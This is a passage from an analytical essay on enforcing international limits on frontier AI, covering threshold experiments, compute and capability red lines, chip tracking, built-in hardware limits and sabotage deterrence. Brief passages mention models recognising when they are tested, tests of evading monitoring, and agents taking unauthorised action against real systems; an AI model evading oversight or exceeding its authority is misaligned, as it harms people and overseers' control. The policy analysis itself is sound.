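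The average threshold was 150 in every version, so the task was no harder on average, but a wider range reduced the reward for buying one more chip. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent return. With a range of ten chips, it reduces the risk of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. With a range of 20, it reduces the risk by 5 percentage points, which is worth 75 cents. Once the range exceeds about 15.8 chips (15 ÷ 0.95), buying another chip loses the individual money on average, although the group would still gain. Promises also became less reliable. When players knew the threshold, 98 per cent of them bought at least as much as they had pledged, but at the widest range only 18 per cent did.

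This result is weaker when the game is repeated. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play over ten rounds. Groups that knew the threshold had an average 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 42 per cent for groups facing a very wide range of possible thresholds. The chance was 61 per cent when a mid-game warning placed the threshold within 10 per cent, but with only ten groups in each version, the increase could have been luck. A vaguer warning did not help.

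*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports a later experiment by the same researchers in which the danger point moved, which is closer to the situation with AI. It involved 750 people playing in groups of five. Some groups at first expected to need about 100 tokens, then learned halfway through that they would need about 150. They contributed more, but only 36 per cent of the groups with a precise warning reached 150, and 28 per cent of those with a rougher one. Even among groups that knew from the start that they needed exactly 150, only 64 per cent succeeded, so certainty evidently helps less when avoiding the danger requires larger contributions.

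The problem is probably harder with AI than in these games. The players failed together by contributing too little, whereas a single AI developer could cross a dangerous threshold while everyone else held back. That developer might also expect to gain from crossing it. The players also agreed that a threshold existed, while AI experts disagree about whether there is one.

Fear of a catastrophe deters people only if they know roughly where it begins. When they do not, Barrett and Dannenberg conclude, countries need to create penalties, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Governments cannot locate the danger point for AI, but they can agree on a limit well short of it and punish anyone who crosses that limit. The parties would then know exactly where the penalty began, even if they were still unsure where the danger did. This is a reason to prefer a limit whose crossing others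 can see over a ban that relies mainly on a shared fear of extinction.

### Four candidates for the line

A limit on training compute is the easiest of these to state. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will need before starting it, and a large run needs many chips. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ as its threshold for systemic risk.

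Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ on its own could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on a Chinese technology site. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

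A limit on measured capability would track the danger more closely. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a version of this in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text after its first and largest stage of training, and lower is better. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a specified milestone in monitoring AI. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at 0.76 began solving major open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He says nobody could have predicted where the earlier ones would appear.

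Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss (0.876) and scored 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.88 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

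A cap on perplexity would leave a large loophole, because models can become more capable without lowering their perplexity. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated that among models anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rises about 52 per cent as fast as it does at the frontier of those models. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, the cap could at most halve the pace of progress.

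Inspectors could instead test finished models. Kaplan favours combining capability benchmarks with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, among other measures. However, a model's score depends on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities, and the developer may prefer a low score. Pachocki also expects models to become better at recognising when they are being tested.

A line at automated AI research would address the fear that AI will improve itself faster than people can follow. Companies have begun to measure this automation. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 and took part in more than 90 per cent. A treaty could cap the share of research that AI leads, but the parties would have to agree on what counts as leading.

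The companies also hold almost all of the evidence. The evaluation group METR spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the company appeared to have crossed it already. If it has, outsiders cannot tell exactly when.

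Governments have mostly chosen to restrict how AI is used. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Those rules prohibit uses of AI nearly four times as often as they prohibit capabilities, so enforcement begins only after harm occurs. A ban on a specific act, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, can be very clear, but it is less helpful when a system does damage before anyone has put it to use. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

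| Line | Clarity | Closeness to the danger | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | High | Low, and changes as algorithms improve | Moderate, if inspectors can track chips |
| Measured capability | Moderate, depends on the test | High, if the test is good | Low without access to the model |
| Automated AI research | Low, since it rises by degrees | High for runaway self-improvement | Low, since companies hold the evidence |
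| Use | High for specific acts | High for misuse, low for loss of control | Moderate, but often only after harm |

The best compromise is probably to have inspectors enforce a limit on compute, and to use capability tests and data on automated research to decide what that limit should be. Compute is the only candidate that lets inspectors act before a dangerous model exists without first having to agree on how dangerous it would be, but the limit would have to keep changing.

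### How a compute limit wears away

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance, by placing many different tests on a single scale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives their result as roughly a sixfold gain each year. If that continues, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now will achieve what today would take

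10²⁴ × 6³ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

The draft superintelligence agreement sets its main ceiling on training compute at 10²⁴ FLOP. By late 2029, more efficient training methods could let a developer stay under that ceiling and still match the capability of a present-day run more than twice the size of those behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The treaty would then permit models about as capable as today's frontier.

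The sixfold rate is uncertain. *From AGI to ASI* uses a more cautious threefold gain in its projection, which would lower the three-year figure to 2.7 × 10²⁵. Some new methods may also work less well in small training runs than in large ones. A treaty that restricted research on algorithms should slow the gains further. McCandlish, however, expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of that research.

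With sixfold gains each year, officials would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ operations to about 4.6 × 10²¹ over three years to keep the permitted capability constant. By the draft's figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform that many operations in about three days. Inspectors who had been looking for large data centres would then have to look for equipment that a small office could run.

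Each revision also weakens the number's authority. Schelling thought limits depend on shared expectations, which can form around an arbitrary number only if it stays in place long enough. Changing the number reminds governments that it was arbitrary and gives each of them a chance to demand something in return. Lowering a limit is particularly hard because it outlaws work that some developers had been doing legally. When Anthropic backed California's law in 2025, it called 10²⁶ a starting point, and by the following June it was recommending a tenth of that, so a wary government could reasonably ask how long the new figure would last.

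Negotiators could reduce the problem by agreeing on a schedule from the start, as they did for ozone-depleting chemicals. The limit might fall by a set factor every year unless the parties voted to change it. Governments would then come to expect the schedule rather than any one number, and if the parties deadlocked, the limit would keep falling instead of losing its effect. If the chosen factor proved wrong, the schedule would need revising too.

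### Finding the chips and accounting for their work

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain how one government could check another's compliance with a compute limit. Inspectors would first locate the AI chips. They could start immediately by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to make sure nobody removes them. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the few factories that make them rather than search for secret data centres, because developers are learning to train one model across many small sites. Inspectors might also verify the location of future chips by timing their responses to signals from servers around the world.

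Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. A data centre could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could re-run samples of that work in a facility both governments trusted. They would add up the unexplained chip-hours and check whether they were enough for a forbidden training run. Another method is to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips, leaving enough to send out a model's answers but too little to train a large model across the groups.

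The margin for error is small. At the draft agreement's rates, 160 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about ten weeks, so a data centre with 16,000 of them could complete a forbidden run in that time by hiding 1 per cent of its capacity.

Tracking the chips has to be just as thorough. By the same arithmetic, 3,200 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, one of several suppliers, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Diverting one in 600 of those would supply the 3,200. A secret project would also need chips for experiments, but it could still be small compared with the industry.

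If an agreement limited capability as well, inspectors would have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use. Some existing chips have secure areas that can run a test approved by both sides while hiding the model from the inspectors and the test from the developer. Scher and Thiergart doubt that these chips could withstand an attack by a determined government.

They conclude that verification is probably feasible even at short notice, but most of their technical methods would take years to develop. Until then, governments would have to allow each other more physical access. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers could also begin immediately.

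### Detecting violations or preventing them

Detection helps only if somebody acts on it, as the North Korean case showed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a way to build the limits into the chips themselves. Each AI chip would have a secure processor beside it, in a case designed to disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could either give other governments reliable reports of what the chip was doing or refuse any work that broke the agreed rules.

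Rules built into the chips give a government's rivals more time to respond if it decides to leave the agreement. The departing government must first defeat the chips' secure processors or make new chips, whereas under an agreement that only detects violations, it could start a forbidden run the same day on the chips it already has. Aarne and Petrie also consider rules that expire unless the parties renew them, after which the chips would fall back on a basic set.

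If someone found a secret flaw in the chips, it might work on every one of them while other governments went on trusting the chips' reports. Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors examined one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices, but only about a 10 per cent chance of catching a batch of 100. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a large illegal training run, which would require many compromised chips, but a poor one against theft, since a single compromised device may be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

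A faulty rule could also halt lawful work across a whole economy, and whoever controlled the updates would have power over everyone else's AI. Governments have reason to worry about hidden weaknesses, because many people suspect that the US National Security Agency planted some in two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie would address this by giving each chip two secure processors, one from each rival bloc, and having the chip lock if the two disagree.

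On balance, built-in limits suit a technology for which a late response could be useless, as long as human inspectors keep checking for tampering. Most chips now in use lack such limits, but Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. An agreement signed before then would have to rely on detection alone at first.

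### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that governments could deter each other from seeking dominance through AI without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. A state that saw a rival making such an attempt would sabotage the project. It might start with covert cyberattacks to spoil the training of a model, then bomb data centres if these failed. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and argued that the great powers were already close to it because large data centres are hard to hide or defend. To make it more stable, they suggested that governments spell out how they would escalate and build data centres away from cities.

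The proposal meets one requirement of deterrence over a decisive technology, that the response come before the rival succeeds. Its main weakness is that a government has to decide when to attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves one model at a time, and each improvement looks too small to justify bombing another country. A government that waits for a stronger reason may wait until the rival has already taken the decisive step. The uncertainty over Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration shows how hard the judgement could be. Even with the company's cooperation, evaluators struggled to say how much its research had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would know less.

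Supporters can reply that governments could answer small advances with small acts of sabotage rather than wait for one moment, and that a rival unable to predict the next act might hold back. But covert sabotage may look like an ordinary technical failure, in which case it delays the project without deterring anybody. An open attack on a nuclear-armed country could start a war. Sabotage also works best against large, visible data centres, and a few thousand dispersed chips would be much harder to find.

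An agreed line would supply some of what a strategy of sabotage lacks. An unauthorised training run above a published limit is a specific event, and the government responsible would know beforehand that others regarded it as grounds for action. Sabotage is therefore more convincing as a last resort for enforcing a treaty than as a replacement for one.

### If China cheats and democracies comply

Many opponents of an agreement argue that it would bind only the countries that keep their word. In a democracy, journalists, courts and disaffected employees make a large secret project hard to sustain, but the Chinese government could order a laboratory to break the rules and punish anyone who talked. There is a precedent in the Soviet Union, which ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention that banned such weapons.

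That programme faced no inspectors. Scher and Thiergart assume that a well-resourced government will try to cheat, and their main methods rely on counting chips rather than on anyone's honesty. China also has less computing power to cheat with. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The shortage would probably slow a secret research programme, which needs computing power for many experiments. It is less likely to stop a single training run, for which a few thousand good chips might be enough.

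China has publicly been more supportive of international rules than the United States, and in 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. But it objects to American export controls on chips, and its endorsements of safety have been too general to show whether it would admit foreign inspectors to its data centres.

Chinese officials could make the same objection in reverse. The United States has far more computing power and could break out of an agreement faster. Its companies keep their strongest models private, and one of them redacted much of an independent assessment of its research. The United States also left the Iran nuclear deal while Iran was complying with it. An agreement would have to protect each side from the other, which is a reason to subject both to identical inspections.

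The fear of unequal compliance is a strong argument against an unverified ban on superintelligence, because one secret success could decide the contest. It is a weaker argument against a treaty with chip tracking and low thresholds, because a cheating government would have to avoid detection at several stages. Such a treaty could also let each government suspend its obligations as soon as the other turned inspectors away, so neither would knowingly comply alone.

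Scher and Thiergart also mention that if export controls and better security preserved the American lead, Washington could restrain its own companies for a while without China's agreement. That would avoid Chinese cheating in the short term. But it would depend on a government that has so far refused to slow its companies down. It would also depend on the export controls that China most resents, so it could make a later agreement harder to reach.
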